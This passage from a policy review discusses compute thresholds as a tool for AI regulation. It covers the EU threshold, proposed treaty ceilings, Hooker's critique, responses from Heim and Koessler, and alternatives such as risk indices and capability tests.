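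Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, despite requests from experts and governments. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to MLex. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent advocate of AI safety, also supports revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption of risk. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly.

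Regulators have conflicting reasons to raise and to lower a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that better methods let developers build the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips bring more and smaller companies above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless would be another reason to raise it. A regulator who raises the threshold to keep the workload manageable may exempt models more capable than those it originally covered.

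Treaties that would halt development need lower limits than laws that require reports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling and 10²⁰ FLOP per second as a limit on cluster capacity. A stricter draft agreement by researchers at MIRI would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

A limit on cluster capacity allows inspectors to act before a training run begins. Reaching 10²⁰ FLOP per second takes about 100,000 H100 chips, which at 40% utilisation would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. A cluster that large could exceed the ceiling within days, so a treaty that relied only on detecting the run itself would leave inspectors very little time.

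A low ceiling on training compute leaves room for methods to improve. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep such a model out of reach for about 25 months if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, or about 15 months if it falls 6-fold a year. But the ceiling would also ban many models that are probably harmless. DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be over the limit.

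### The dispute over compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler are among the main defenders of compute thresholds, but they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They want regulators to use it only as an initial filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, and to choose safeguards based on tests of the model. Their reasons for using compute are mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and small companies stay exempt because they can't afford large runs.

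Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail". She notes that neither the EU nor the US justified the number it chose, and argues that no one can choose well because researchers are too poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also shows that small models increasingly beat large ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B.

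The comparison between Falcon 180B and Llama 3 8B is less damaging to compute thresholds than it looks, because it compares parameters, not compute. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but it was trained on only 3.5 trillion tokens, while Llama was trained on about 15 trillion. By the formula 6ND, Falcon took about five times as much compute. Compute still clearly ranks the two models wrongly, but this doesn't matter to a filter set at 10²⁵ FLOP, because both models are below it. Such a filter fails only if dangerous models fall below the threshold.

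Hooker's stronger argument is that once a measure becomes a target, developers have a reason to evade it by keeping the number down, and vague rules about what to count make this easy. Heim and Koessler reply that compute is hard to game, since a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. That is true for pretraining alone, but *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute at inference. The growth of reasoning training and distillation since 2024 has strengthened Hooker's argument.

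Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentile of each year's models, together with a risk index that combines several measures. A percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would exempt a dangerous model if enough larger ones came out the same year. The index should predict danger better than compute does. If it includes test results, though, regulators can calculate it only for a finished model. Belfield considers this too late, because a model can do harm or be stolen before anyone tests it.

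Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues against critics that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. This was a good argument when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison. But GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 and, if Epoch AI's estimates are right, used less training compute. Developers no longer publish the figures that would show how common such cases are.

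*The California Report* takes a position between these two. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute alone, and say that it may work best as an easy initial screen, if regulators use it at all. They would rather let a rule's purpose determine which models it covers. A law against misuse could cover models that do well on tests of dangerous skills, and a law about disruption to society could cover models with many users. They admit that it is unclear which risk tests are trustworthy enough, and that the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it.

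Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, depart from the usual view by preferring compute to tests of dangerous capabilities as the trigger for a pause. They argue that a test can detect only the dangers its designers thought of. A compute limit also applies before the model exists. They would use tests in support, lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of general performance with less compute than before.

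Their argument has force if the aim is to prevent a model from being built, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But a compute limit can still share some of the weaknesses of tests. A limit based on benchmark results will be too high if the benchmarks miss an important ability, and a model below the limit may have dangers that nobody foresaw. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore call for a substantial safety margin. Its size should depend on how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous capability is falling, and estimates of that rate range from 2-fold to more than 50-fold a year.
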